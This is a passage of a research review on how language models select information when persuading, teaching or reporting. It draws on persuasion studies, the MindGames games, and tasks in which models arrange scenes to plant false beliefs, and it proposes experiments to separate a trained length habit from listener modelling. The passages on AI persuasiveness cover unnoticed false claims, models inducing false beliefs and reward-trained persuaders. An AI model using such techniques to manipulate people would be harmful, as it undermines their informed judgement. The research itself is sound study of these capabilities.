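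The models still won clearly. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours with a coaching tool that let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have said in their place.

The researchers also added a version of the AI with roughly the debaters' message length and response time.

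| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Persuasion compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

The restriction eliminated the AI's lead over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Listeners were randomly assigned to the restricted version, so the 4.2-point drop is experimental evidence, the best so far, that a model's persuasiveness depends on how much it can say.

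The restriction changed both the length and the speed of replies, so either could be responsible. A listener who waits a minute and a half for each reply may lose interest or think of objections. Listeners' ratings suggest that the content was responsible. Compared with listeners who talked to the unrestricted AI, those who talked to the restricted one gave ratings about 12 points lower for its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only 6 to 7 points lower for enjoyment and feeling understood.

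The restriction also cut the number of claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, average persuasiveness rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of claims (R² = 0.89). Each doubling of the number of claims therefore went with about the same increase in persuasiveness, so the tenth claim adds much less than the second. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well (R² = 0.75). When the researchers analyzed the numbers of claims and words together, claims were more strongly associated with persuasiveness.

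### What coaching did for the debaters

After coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims per conversation, which was just 1.6 more claims because they had been making only about three. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), which is not statistically significant. The AI gained 4.2 points when it went from 12 claims to 37, or about 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, 54% more claims should add about 1.6 points. The debaters' interval includes both that gain and zero, so their result doesn't show whether the extra claims helped.

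The tie between the coached debaters and the restricted AI is harder to explain by counting claims. The AI made about 12 per conversation and the debaters four or five. By the same calculation, the AI should have been ahead by more than 3 points, well outside the interval around zero. Either each of the debaters' claims persuaded more than each of the AI's, or the delays and the word limit hurt the AI in ways unrelated to claims. The debaters may have chosen facts that suited their listeners better. The study can't show this, because the researchers counted claims and checked their accuracy but did not measure how well each one suited the listener.

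In 71% of the human conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the listener's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and they were 6.0 points less persuasive than the AI's.

The researchers in this study prompted the models to provide information, because the earlier study had found that strategy the most effective. The long, fact-filled replies were therefore partly a result of the prompt. The experiments show that providing a lot of information works when models are asked to do it, but not whether the same models would do it unprompted, which limits what we can conclude about o3's habit. In MindGames, nobody told o3 to supply many facts, but its messages were capped at 300 characters, close to the length of the restricted AI's replies.

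Models have not always had this advantage. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared models with human persuaders and found no overall difference. Seven of the 12 comparisons used single messages of under 500 words, mostly by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which left the models little room to give more information than a person. But the studies also differed in topic and in how they measured persuasion, and none of these differences significantly predicted the results by itself.

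### Why would more claims persuade?

Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible reasons why the number of claims predicts persuasion, and say that their data can't distinguish them. Each claim may persuade the listener a little more. More claims may make it more likely that the listener hears the one argument that matters to them. Or listeners may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

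The diminishing returns fit the idea that listeners are searching for one decisive argument. Suppose each claim independently has a 5% chance of being the one that moves a particular listener. The probability that at least one of n claims does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 21% for 4.6 claims, 46% for 12 and 85% for 37. A persuader who first asked which argument mattered could get the same result with a single claim. On this account, a persuader who doesn't ask can make many claims instead, because the useless ones do no harm.

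The idea that numbers impress people comes from older research on persuasion. In the 1980s the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model, which distinguishes two ways of responding to a message. Listeners who are able and motivated to think about the message weigh its arguments (the central route). Others rely on surface cues, such as whether the speaker seems expert (the peripheral route). Moore and colleagues describe the peripheral route as the default because it takes less effort.

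The number of arguments can matter on both routes, but in different ways. Nine arguments may impress an inattentive listener whatever their content. An attentive listener should be persuaded by nine good arguments but may think less of a case supported by nine bad ones. A speaker who tells a lot without choosing carefully should therefore be most persuasive to inattentive listeners.

The evidence on which route persuasion took in the political conversations is mixed. Listeners seemed unable to tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's feeling that the persuader had lied, and false claims were as strongly associated with a sense of having learned something as true ones were. That looks like shallow processing, although even a careful listener can't check a statistic in the middle of a chat.

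The duration of the effects, however, is some evidence that the AI did not merely overwhelm people. Opinions formed with little thought tend to fade sooner, so if it had, its effects should have faded faster than those of human persuaders. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 (14% of the original), and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4 (5%). The human figure is too uncertain to show that the AI's effects faded more slowly, but there is no sign that they faded faster.

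The AI's advantage was also somewhat larger among listeners who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4 for the better informed. This could be because facts persuade by filling gaps in people's knowledge, or because people who know little about a topic are more easily impressed by a long list of them.

### Do weak arguments spoil strong ones?

A persuader who says everything will include weak arguments among the strong ones. Whether the weak ones help or hurt depends on how listeners combine them. Suppose a strong argument is worth 8 points to a listener and a weak one 2. If listeners add arguments up, the weak one helps by raising the total to 10. If they take the average, the pair is worth 5, and the speaker would have done better to make only the strong argument. Psychologists call this loss a dilution effect.

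None of these studies tested dilution directly by adding weak arguments to a fixed set of strong ones, but the overall pattern makes a large dilution effect unlikely in conversations of this kind. If listeners averaged the strength of the arguments, the AI would have become less persuasive when it went from 12 claims to 37, unless the extra claims were stronger than the first 12. Instead, it gained 4.2 points. The diminishing returns could reflect some dilution, but they could also occur if listeners add up arguments of decreasing strength.

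The closest thing to evidence against longer messages is the negative coefficient for message length in MindGames, but it may only reflect the short farewells in games the persuader had already won.

Language models respond to length more crudely when they are the listeners. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), models tried to talk one another out of correct answers to exam questions. A persuader succeeded in 46% of cases with its argument alone and in 66% when it also sent the reasoning it had written beforehand. The success rate was 62% when that reasoning was replaced with meaningless padding of the same length, and 71% when it was replaced with one repeated sentence. Using another model's reasoning on the same question lowered the rate to 32%, so poor content could still make a message less persuasive.

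In the persuasion studies, people did not respond this way to length without content, and claims mattered more than word count. A model trained against other models' judgements might therefore learn that length persuades. It would be more likely to learn that content persuades if people were the judges.

### What typical listeners could teach a model

In the political studies, a persuader could do well by stating many relevant claims for one side without first asking the listener much. Each additional claim helped a little on average, false claims seldom aroused suspicion, and knowing the listener's background added less than half a point. A model that associated information with success would have learned something true about these listeners. They were paid participants in text conversations of about ten minutes, but there is little reason to think that an extra fact makes a persuader less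 convincing to people elsewhere.

A speaker who understands the listener will also tell a lot if extra facts do no harm. With typical listeners, extra facts appear to do no harm or even help slightly, so o3's success with people fits the listener-model explanation as well as the length-reward explanation.

However, the lesson depends on which claims the persuader makes. In the political studies, the persuader argued for or against one position and chose claims that supported its side, so more claims meant more reasons to agree. Nobody measured what happens when a persuader also volunteers facts that favour another option, which is how a persuader loses to the rational bot.

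With ordinary people, a model can often guess which facts those are, because most people like lower costs and cleaner seas. If o3 relied on such guesses, it should have done better with listeners who had their own values than with those who had arbitrary ones. In Hidden, it won 43% of 23 games with listeners who had their own values and 51% of 43 games with those who had arbitrary ones. The difference is not meaningful with so few games, but the results don't support the idea that o3 succeeded by guessing what people usually want.

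Telling a lot usually works because most facts are harmless to the persuader's case and most listeners ask about what matters to them. A model could have learned that it works without learning why. With typical people, it would behave the same way in either case. The difference would show in the Hidden condition, where the instructions hint that extra facts can backfire, because a persuader who knew why the approach usually works would have had a reason to ask first.

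## Can models choose information by what a listener lacks?

A model like o3 can pick suitable facts when it is given a list of what a listener knows and values. In ordinary life, a speaker has no such list and has to notice that the listener's knowledge matters, find out what the listener knows, and leave out what would not help. Several experiments test parts of this ability, and models do very well in some and very badly in others.

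### A hint, an example and a form

Moore and colleagues gave o1-preview altered versions of Hidden but kept the bot and its rules the same. A hint did little for the model's win rate, while an example game raised it to 60% and a fixed form for its messages raised it to 80%. Because there were so few games, the 95% intervals are wide, at roughly 39–78% for the example and 58–92% for the form. The form may therefore be no better than the example, but both clearly helped.

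The hint and the form offered the model the same four moves: disclosing facts, asking what the other player likes, asking what the other player knows about the proposals, and asking which proposal the other player prefers. In the hint, the researchers also told the model that it could expect truthful answers.

Something else about the form must have made the difference. On every turn, o1-preview filled in a template with four blanks, three of them for questions, instead of writing persuasive prose. It could use any combination of the blanks, so it never had to give up a question to state a fact. The bot answered in the same notation, with a number for each value. The program also read the entries directly, without GPT-4o's labels, so it could not overlook a disclosure. Any of these changes could have helped.

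The form seems to have both revealed an unused ability and made the task easier. o1-preview could evidently use the bot's answers all along, but did not show this in free conversation. The form also spared it from having to think of asking. Moore and colleagues consider thinking of the right question essential to theory of mind, because it implies an accurate model of the other player. On that view, the form supplied what they had designed the game to test.

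In the example game, a scripted persuader asks about everything and then states only the minimum needed. o1-preview could also copy this routine without knowing why it works, although it still had to find the right two facts because the example used different effects and values.

The weaker models asked more questions without winning more, so a researcher shouldn't just count questions. A model can ask because somebody told it to and then not use the answers. DeepSeek-R1 asked more and won more only when it had the form.

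In the remaining version, o1-preview had to get a laboratory experiment past an automated screening system, and the attributes were the metals caesium, molybdenum and selenium. There are probably few stock arguments for why a machine should want more of these metals. o1-preview asked about everything in more games than usual, but the improvements in winning that Moore and colleagues report came from the example and the form. This makes it less likely that o1-preview lost mainly because it was reciting familiar arguments.

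The form is also relevant to the length-reward explanation. o1-preview could have entered all nine facts at once, which always loses, but in at least 16 games it did not. If training had given it a habit of telling a lot, the habit apparently applied only to conversational prose and not to filling in a template, as one would expect if it came from rewards for chat replies. However, a model that had no such habit and simply had not thought of asking would have improved in the same way.

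### One link to teach

In Harootonian and colleagues' teaching task, a model may reveal only one link, so it can't give the learner a lot of information. The learner moves down the network, straight or diagonally, and takes the best route among the links it knows. Harootonian and colleagues call the points at the nodes "rewards", but these are unrelated to the rewards that developers use in training.

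The ideal teacher picks the link with the highest average gain for the learner. The main rival rule, the reward heuristic, picks links by the points at their two ends. The two can disagree, as a small network shows. The learner starts at S, which has no points. S leads to L (1 point) and R (3 points). L leads to Y (1 point), while R leads to Y and Z (2 points). The learner takes S–L–Y and collects 2 points, although S–R–Z would have earned 5.

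The learner must know S–L and L–Y. Each of the other three links may be known or unknown, which makes eight combinations. But a learner who knew S–R and at least one link out of R would have gone through R, so three of the eight combinations are impossible. The other five are equally likely. In four of them the learner doesn't know S–R, and in one the learner knows S–R but neither link out of R.

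| Link revealed | Points at its two ends | Cases in which it helps | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| S–R | 3 | 3 of 5 | 1.6 |
| R–Z | 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.6 |
| R–Y | 4 | 1 of 5 | 0.4 |
| L–Y | 2 | none | 0 |
| S–L | 1 | none | 0 |

The reward heuristic picks R–Z, which is useless to a learner who doesn't know how to reach R. The ideal teacher picks S–R. Harootonian and colleagues score each choice by dividing its average gain by the best available gain, so a teacher who revealed R–Z would score 0.6/1.6, or about 0.38.

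A teacher could also choose S–R without thinking about the learner, by looking for the link that opens the most valuable route. That strategy can't be distinguished from the ideal teacher's using only one network, so Harootonian and colleagues used 20 networks and their mirror images. They compared the ideal teacher with several other rules, including two that treat the task as a puzzle about routes.

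The researchers tested 12 models, usually in 30 to 40 separate runs each, and gave no feedback between trials. Most models scored close to the ideal teacher. The ideal teacher's formula also predicted the choices of most models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, better than any rival rule. Results were most mixed for o3-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. People were more divided than the models. Some taught like the ideal teacher, and others followed the points.

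This is better evidence of attention to a listener's gaps than the Revealed games provide, because the teacher has to infer what the learner doesn't know instead of reading it from a list. A learned mapping from routes to links could still imitate that inference, though. The one-link limit also hides what matters most for the conjecture, which is how much a model tells when it is free to choose. A model that would reveal nine links if allowed might still score highly by picking the best one.

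In a second experiment, before choosing a link to teach, some models had to mark three links that the learner probably didn't know, while others had to mark the three links with the most points. The models generally marked the links well. Marking the missing links had improved people's teaching, and the improvement lasted after the researchers dropped the extra step. The models showed no consistent improvement, and several taught worse after marking the links with the most points. The lack of improvement may be partly because most models were already near the top of the scale. But some also taught worse right after marking the missing links, so a model can correctly identify what a learner lacks and then fail to use that information when choosing what to teach.

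### Arranging what others see

Slater and colleagues designed a task in which a model controls what others learn by moving objects and characters between rooms, without telling them anything. Some goals require only true beliefs, such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she is there. Other goals include at least one false belief.

| Persuader | Goals achieved, true beliefs | Goals achieved, false beliefs |
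|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% |
| People | 89% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 0.2% |

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, did as well as GPT-5 with true beliefs but achieved only one of the 440 goals that involved false ones. A character who sees everything will usually believe the truth, so a persuader can produce true beliefs without hiding anything. To produce a false belief, the persuader has to get a character out of the room at the right moment. Showing everybody everything, which is the visual equivalent of telling a lot, therefore works only for true beliefs. GPT-5's lead over people came entirely from the false beliefs, as the difference with true beliefs was not significant.

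Slater and colleagues also turned each goal into a reading test by generating a story in which the goal came about and asking the models what each character believed and where everything was. For false-belief goals, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly 84% of the time but brought about only 34% of the same goals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 81% and 48%. These models could often predict a belief that they couldn't produce. Some of that gap is probably ordinary difficulty with planning, because bringing about a goal means taking several steps and making all its parts true at once. GPT-5 had no such gap, with 77% on the questions and 80% on the goals.

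GPT-5 can therefore withhold information very selectively, at least when it has a complete record of who saw what and doesn't need to ask. The 40 people in this comparison were paid, had passed two practice tasks and worked with a drag-and-drop picture of the rooms, so the 55% doesn't measure the performance of skilled or highly motivated people.

### Between silence and full disclosure

In 2011, the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published a theory, called Bayesian persuasion, of when it helps to reveal only part of what one knows. Suppose that one in five of a dealer's used bicycles is sound, and that a buyer will buy a bicycle only if it is at least 50% likely to be sound. The dealer sells none by saying nothing, and 20% of them by truthfully reporting the condition of every bicycle.

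A third dealer announces a policy of recommending every sound bicycle and a quarter of the faulty ones. The chance that a recommended bicycle is sound is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8), or 50%, so the buyer pays, and this dealer sells 40% of the bicycles. The buyer is rational, and their average belief that a bicycle is sound is still 20% (40% of bicycles at 50%, and the rest at zero), as Bayes' rule requires under any policy. The dealer can only choose how to spread that average over different beliefs, and does best by putting as much weight as possible on beliefs just strong enough to make the buyer pay. As in MindGames, revealing some of the information persuades better than revealing none or all of it.

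The dealer's advantage depends on the buyer knowing the policy and trusting the dealer to keep to it. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) objects that a language model usually gives advice after it has seen the relevant facts and can't bind itself to a policy that outsiders could verify. The paper therefore uses the theory of cheap talk, which assumes no such commitment. In the standard case, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, and the adviser wants the listener to act as if it were higher by b. The adviser can credibly distinguish at most seven ranges of the number when b = 0.01, and at most two when b = 0.12. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) keeps the original theory and has the persuader state its policy in the conversation.

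*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses Bayesian persuasion to build a test in which one model tries to move another towards a claim from an online debate. The listener's position is measured on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). With a small Llama model as the listener, DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 in three, while GPT-4o gained 0.06 in one round and 0.62 in three.

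Cheng and You then trained an even smaller Llama model to persuade, using the listener's change of position as the reward. Its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38, and it also became more persuasive to two other models that weren't used in training. They observed that the trained model put more information into its messages and expressed its certainty more carefully. This bears directly on the conjecture about o3, since the model apparently learned to tell more from a reward for persuading, with no bonus for length. However, they illustrated this with examples and did not count facts, and the listener was another model.

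The test is less informative about whether models choose facts to suit the listener. A persuader arguing for one side of a debate can pick only supporting points, and none of them works like the third proposal in MindGames. Cheng and You measured adaptation by the similarity between a model's messages. The larger models' messages became more varied during the conversation, which Cheng and You take as a sign of strategic disclosure. But a speaker who went through a long list of arguments and ignored the listener would also produce varied messages.

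The listeners also differed greatly in how far one message moved them. One message from the untrained small Llama moved the Mistral listener by 1.21 points, about five times as far as one message from DeepSeek-R1 had moved the Llama listener. Gains of that size reflect the listener more than the persuader's skill.

### One revealing word

Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2026), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, had language models play the board game The Chameleon in groups of four. Three players know which of 16 words is the secret one. The fourth, the chameleon, doesn't, and the others don't know who the chameleon is. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. The three win only if they identify the chameleon and the chameleon then fails to guess the secret word. A good clue shows teammates that the speaker knows the word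 without giving it away to the chameleon.

Three copies of GPT-5 playing against a GPT-5 chameleon identified it in 64 of 100 games, but the chameleon then guessed the secret every time, so the team never won. With other models in the team, the win rate was between 1% and 6%. A team that always gave the same clue, regardless of the secret, would win 23% of games, because it would identify the chameleon by luck a quarter of the time and the chameleon would then guess wrongly 15 times out of 16. This benchmark is somewhat generous because Karabag and colleagues assume the team agrees on its plan beforehand.

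GPT-5 could give only one word per turn, so a habit of writing at length can't explain why its clues gave too much away, though a habit of being informative could. The model that gave these clues also guessed the secret from them. It therefore had the knowledge to see that they were too revealing, but it either didn't check them from the opponent's point of view or couldn't find better ones.

### Writing for a reader who wasn't there

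In most conversations nobody is trying to keep a secret, and the speaker only has to remember what the other person doesn't know. Linguists call the knowledge that people in a conversation can assume they share "common ground". Omar Shaikh and colleagues found in 2024 that language models tend to presume common ground, and that they do less than people to establish it, for example by asking for clarification. Prompting models to establish it made them try more often, but hardly brought their behavior closer to people's.

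Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, found the same problem in eight current models that work as agents. An agent may search papers, run analyses and write notes for itself before it reports to the requester, who sees only the report. Jiang and colleagues counted a report as a failure if the requester couldn't interpret it from what they had already seen, if it was in the wrong language, or if it didn't answer the request. Of 480 reports, 54% failed, with rates ranging from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82% for Claude Opus 5. A language model made these judgements, and on a separate set of 300 reports it agreed with the majority of five human annotators 82% of the time.

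Most of the failed reports contained something the requester could not understand. An agent would cite a paper as "R07", its number in an index that only the agent had consulted, or use a name it had invented for one of its own test runs. Reports that followed a lot of work failed most often. A report can contain many findings and still leave the reader uninformed if it omits the facts needed to understand them.

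Unlike in Hidden, the agents didn't need to ask what the requester knew, because they already had everything the requester had seen, namely the requester's messages and files and their own earlier reports. When Jiang and colleagues told the agents that the requester had seen only those messages and reports, the failure rate didn't measurably change (52% to 50%). It fell to 43% when they also specified what the report must contain, including a definition of every name the requester hadn't seen, and to 36% when a second model rewrote the report to the same specification.

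The hint and the form in MindGames had similar effects. In both studies, a general reminder about the other person helped little, while concrete instructions about what to write helped much more. People also find it hard to set aside what they know when addressing someone who doesn't know it, and Jiang and colleagues cite research on this going back to the 1980s. Jiang and colleagues didn't give people the same reporting task, so the failure rates don't show whether models are worse at it than people.

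*Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) divided the knowledge needed for a task among several models. Three "directors" each see one side of a toy-brick structure and write instructions for a "builder", which has 20 turns to build it. A single GPT-4.1-mini builder that could see all three sides advanced the structure by 62 percentage points. When three directors gave the instructions, progress fell to 10 points, even though every model could still see all the sides. When each director saw only one side, progress fell to about 6 points.

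Most of the loss therefore appeared even when no model lacked information, once the models had to put what they knew into words and act on one another's words. The comparison exaggerates this loss, because the single builder also received three correct moves to choose from on each turn. Still, some of what looks like a failure to consider the listener may be a more general difficulty in giving and following instructions.

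Longer messages from an untrained Qwen director were associated with more failed moves by the GPT-4.1-mini builder, but had no noticeable effect on a stronger builder, GPT-5.4-mini. VanderHoeven and colleagues treat length as a sign of telling too much, but they counted words, so the long messages may instead have been unclear.

They then trained the Qwen director on 6,201 pairs of instructions. The preferred instruction in each pair was the one a builder had chosen to act on. After this training, the builder made fewer failed moves and more correct ones, and the small Qwen model did about as well as GPT-5.4-mini in the same role. So preference training doesn't have to make a speaker less useful to its listener if the preferences come from what a listener could use.

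### What the successful tasks have in common

Models might choose information well only when they have access to what the listener knows and wants. Or they might do better when choosing from a fixed set of moves than when composing their own message.

| Task | Can the model work out the listener's state without asking? | Does it choose from a fixed set of moves? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindGames, Revealed | Yes | No | o3 wins 65% |
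| MindGames, Hidden | No | No | o3 wins 6% |
| MindGames, Hidden with the form | No | Yes | o1-preview wins 80% |
| Teaching one link | Largely | Yes | Most models close to ideal |
| Arranging what characters see | Yes | Yes | GPT-5 achieves 80% of false-belief goals |
| The Chameleon | No | No | Models win 0–6% |
| Reporting on an agent's work | Yes | No | 46% of reports usable |

Access to the listener's state doesn't fully explain the results. The agents had that access but wrote unusable reports, while o1-preview lacked it and won most of its games with the form. Models did well in all three tasks with a fixed set of moves, but they also did well in Revealed, where they wrote freely.

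Perhaps models' success depends on how directly the task draws their attention to the listener. In Revealed, the screen lists what the bot knows and likes next to the facts. The form has blanks for questions, and the teaching instructions present the learner's route as the evidence to use. An agent that writes a report has to search a long record for what the requester has seen, and nothing in the record marks that information as important. This is a pattern across seven tasks with different models and scoring, and it has exceptions, such as the models that did poorly at producing false beliefs even with a fixed set of moves.

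Differences between older and newer models can't fully explain the pattern, because GPT-5 taught like the ideal teacher and kept characters from seeing what they weren't supposed to see, but gave the secret away in The Chameleon. Such a model can probably choose information by what a listener lacks, but often doesn't unless the task leads it to.

In those cases, models may fall back on a habit of telling a lot. That would explain why o3 stated so many facts in Hidden, and possibly why GPT-5's clues were too revealing. It fits the agents' reports less well, because a writer with that habit should have explained what "R07" was. All three failures would also make sense if models tend to write from whatever is in front of them, whether that is the nine facts on the screen, the secret word, or the agent's own notes. Such a model would tell a listener too much or too little depending on how much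 knowledge they happened to share, even if it had never been rewarded for length.

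## What experiments could tell the explanations apart?

o3's Hidden games could have come from a model with a trained habit of telling a lot, from one that wrongly takes extra facts to be harmless, or from one that writes about whatever is in front of it. More games of the same kind won't separate these possibilities. A useful experiment changes one thing, such as what the listener knows, what a fact costs or what training rewards, in a situation where the explanations disagree about what the model will do next. Researchers have run parts of several such experiments, mostly outside persuasion, but the full versions are still proposals.

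### Two listeners who differ in one fact

This proposed design changes only what the listener already knows. It keeps the topic, the three plans and the listener's values fixed, so the same familiar arguments are available in every game. In a version of the earlier AI-policy game, the bot likes safety, speed and trust, and the persuader wants proposal A, which now has two benefits and one drawback.

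| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Bot's total at the start | Bot's total with all nine facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 |

The persuader plays this game against two bots. Neither knows that C lowers safety or that B raises speed and trust. Bot 1 also doesn't know that A raises safety, and Bot 2 doesn't know that A raises speed. Both know everything else, so both initially prefer C. Each has to hear that C lowers safety and that A has the benefit it doesn't know about. A then scores 1 and the other proposals score 0. Both games meet the conditions that Moore and colleagues set for MindGames.

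A persuader who follows the salesman's rule, praising A and criticising its rivals by what the bot likes, beats both bots without noticing the difference. It states three facts, and the one that the bot already knows does no harm. Win rates therefore say little here, and a better measure is

D = P(states a benefit of A | bot lacks it) − P(states it | bot knows it),

averaged over A's two benefits. A persuader who tells each bot exactly what it lacks scores 1. One who ignores what the bot knows scores 0, whether it lists all nine facts, recites stock arguments or follows the salesman's rule. With 200 games against each bot, the standard error of D is at most 5 percentage points. If GPT-4o's labels missed a quarter of the disclosures, D would shrink by about a quarter, but misses that fall equally on both bots can't create a difference that isn't there.

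In Revealed, a persuader with a listener model can reach a high D from its first message. In Hidden, D must be zero until the persuader asks what the bot knows, so researchers should calculate D separately for facts stated before and after the bot's answer. Under the length-reward explanation, D stays near zero throughout. o3's 65% win rate in Revealed is compatible with a D of either 0 or 1, because o3 could have won by matching likes to effects.

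The two games are equally difficult, so difficulty can't explain a difference in what the persuader says. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also uses changes that preserve difficulty, to test agents that move around a grid. It first gives the agents ordinary capability tests, since an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the skill. The equivalent check here is whether the model can win Revealed games at all.

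A low D would still be ambiguous, because MindGames doesn't penalize repeating a fact the bot already knows. Even a persuader that understood the bot perfectly would have no reason to leave such a fact out.

### A price on each fact

Animal psychologists can tell a habit from a goal-directed action by making the goal unappealing. In a test that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson made well known in 1981, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food repellent and give the rat the lever again, without delivering any food, so that it can't learn anything new from pressing. The rat should now press less if it was pressing to get the food, but carry on if it was pressing from habit, because nothing has changed its link between the lever and pressing.

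*Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes the usual method of putting an animal off the food, which is to inject it with lithium chloride so that it comes to associate the injection with the food. Extensively trained animals often keep pressing anyway. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), moderately trained animals tend to stop, so the same action can begin as a means to an end and become a habit.

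In a proposed version for persuaders, a win would add one point and each distinct fact stated would subtract c points. The persuader would learn its score only at the end, for the same reason that the rat gets no food during the test. With c = 0.1, a persuader who wins by stating only the two needed facts scores 0.8. Stating the salesman's three facts scores 0.7, and stating all six effects of A and C scores 0.4. A persuader who states all nine facts loses the game and scores −0.9.

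A persuader that combines the length-reward and listener-model rules gains λ, the strength of its trained leaning, from each fact it states and loses c, the penalty per fact. A harmless but useless fact is therefore worth λ − c, so the persuader should state it while c is below λ and drop it when c rises above λ. The two needed facts are together worth 1 + 2(λ − c), so it should keep them until c reaches λ + ½. If λ is 0.2, it should drop the useless facts at c = 0.2 and the needed ones at c = 0.7.

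D changes at the same point. Below a price of λ, the persuader tells both bots about both of A's benefits, and D is 0. Above it, the persuader tells each bot only about the benefit it lacks, and D is 1, so the price at which D rises gives an estimate of λ. A real model would switch gradually, but researchers could fit λ to its choices, as Harootonian and colleagues fitted rival rules to the choices of the teachers in their study.

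| As the price rises, the persuader ... | D when it can see or has asked what the bot knows | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| drops useless facts at the lowest price, keeps the needed pair and, in Hidden, asks more | Near 1 at any price above zero | Counts against length-reward |
| keeps stating useless and harmful facts, or drops needed ones just as readily, and asks no more than before | Near 0 at every price | Counts against the listener-model explanation |
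| keeps the needed pair but gives up useless facts only at a substantial price | Near 0 at low prices, near 1 at high ones | Both are partly right |
| states the same two or three facts to both bots at every price | Near 0 at every price | Fits neither; suggests stock arguments or the salesman's rule |

The mixed result in the third row would be the most informative because it would show how strong the leaning is. It also seems the most likely result for o3, given its Revealed games.

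When a model loses a point for each fact it states, which facts it drops is stronger evidence than how many. Developers train models to follow instructions, so a model may treat "each fact costs a point" as a request to be brief, and could cut half its facts without considering what the bot needs. If it cut needed facts as often as useless ones, the drop would reflect instruction-following.

The opposite problem is that an announced points penalty may not motivate a model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gave seven models pairs of writing tasks that differed only in what would happen if the work succeeded, such as which group of people would be saved. Blind judges compared the two pieces to see whether a model did better work for the outcome it preferred. As the title indicates, the models did not. A persuader that ignores a penalty may be indifferent to points, so researchers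 should first check that the penalty matters in a game where the two needed facts are marked on the screen.

The closest experiment so far is Ackerman's, which deducted half a point for telling. It could not show whether a penalty makes a model find out a listener's values before telling, because his stories contained no such values to discover.

### A listener who reacts differently

A price resembles the animal test only loosely, because Adams and Dickinson spoiled the outcome and left the action alone. A closer copy would announce halfway through a game that a win no longer earns anything, and count how many facts the persuader goes on to state. But even a persuader who stopped at once might not understand why telling had worked. *Predictive representations* describes a way of choosing actions, the successor representation, that can pass the classic test without a working model of the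 situation. Applied to persuasion, it amounts to

value of telling = Σₒ M(tell, o) × R(o).

M is the stored expectation of how often telling leads to outcome o, and R is the current value of that outcome. If agreement loses its value, R falls and the telling stops immediately. But M changes only with experience, so this kind of persuader would keep telling for a while after facts stopped leading to agreement.

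Researchers could test whether a persuader has a causal understanding of its listener by changing how the listener reacts and telling the persuader in advance. Suppose the listener ignores all praise of a proposal until the persuader has admitted one of its drawbacks. In the AI-policy game, the persuader can safely admit that A lowers trust, because both bots already know it. A persuader with a causal understanding should admit this in its first message. One that relies on a stored link between praise and agreement should need to lose a few games before it does, and if it starts each game with no memory of earlier ones, as o3 did, it should never adjust.

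A model trained to be open might admit the drawback to anyone, so the experiment has to compare against how often it admits it to an ordinary bot. This design is also a proposal.

### Separate limits on words and facts

Limiting message length and information separately could show whether a model has been trained to write a lot or to tell a lot. MindGames limits only message length, and that limit may well restrain o3. In a published game about ocean energy, several of o3's messages to a human listener break off mid-word, and the listener asks it to explain seabed scouring again. Hackenburg and colleagues' restriction on AI persuaders reduced words, claims and speed together, so it doesn't separate length from information.

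The proposed version would combine a limit of 100, 300 or 900 characters per message with a limit of two, four or nine distinct facts per game. A model that learned to write at length should fill the available characters even when it may state only two facts, by repeating or elaborating them. A model that learned to supply information should state as many facts as it is allowed, using fewer characters for each as messages get shorter. A model that learned to persuade by tracking what the listener knows should behave almost the same under either limit once it knows what the bot lacks, since two facts fit into 100 characters.

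The limit of two facts also makes the win rate more useful, because it rules out the trick of describing everything except the third proposal and gives each level of understanding its own expected score. Against the two bots in the AI-policy game, a persuader who picked two of the nine facts at random would win 3% of the time (1 in 36). One who picked two of the six effects of A and C would win 7% (1 in 15). If the persuader knew what the bot valued and picked two of the three favourable facts, it would win a third of its games. It could raise that to half by working out that a bot preferring C can't know about C's effect on safety. To win consistently, it would have to ask what the bot knows about A.

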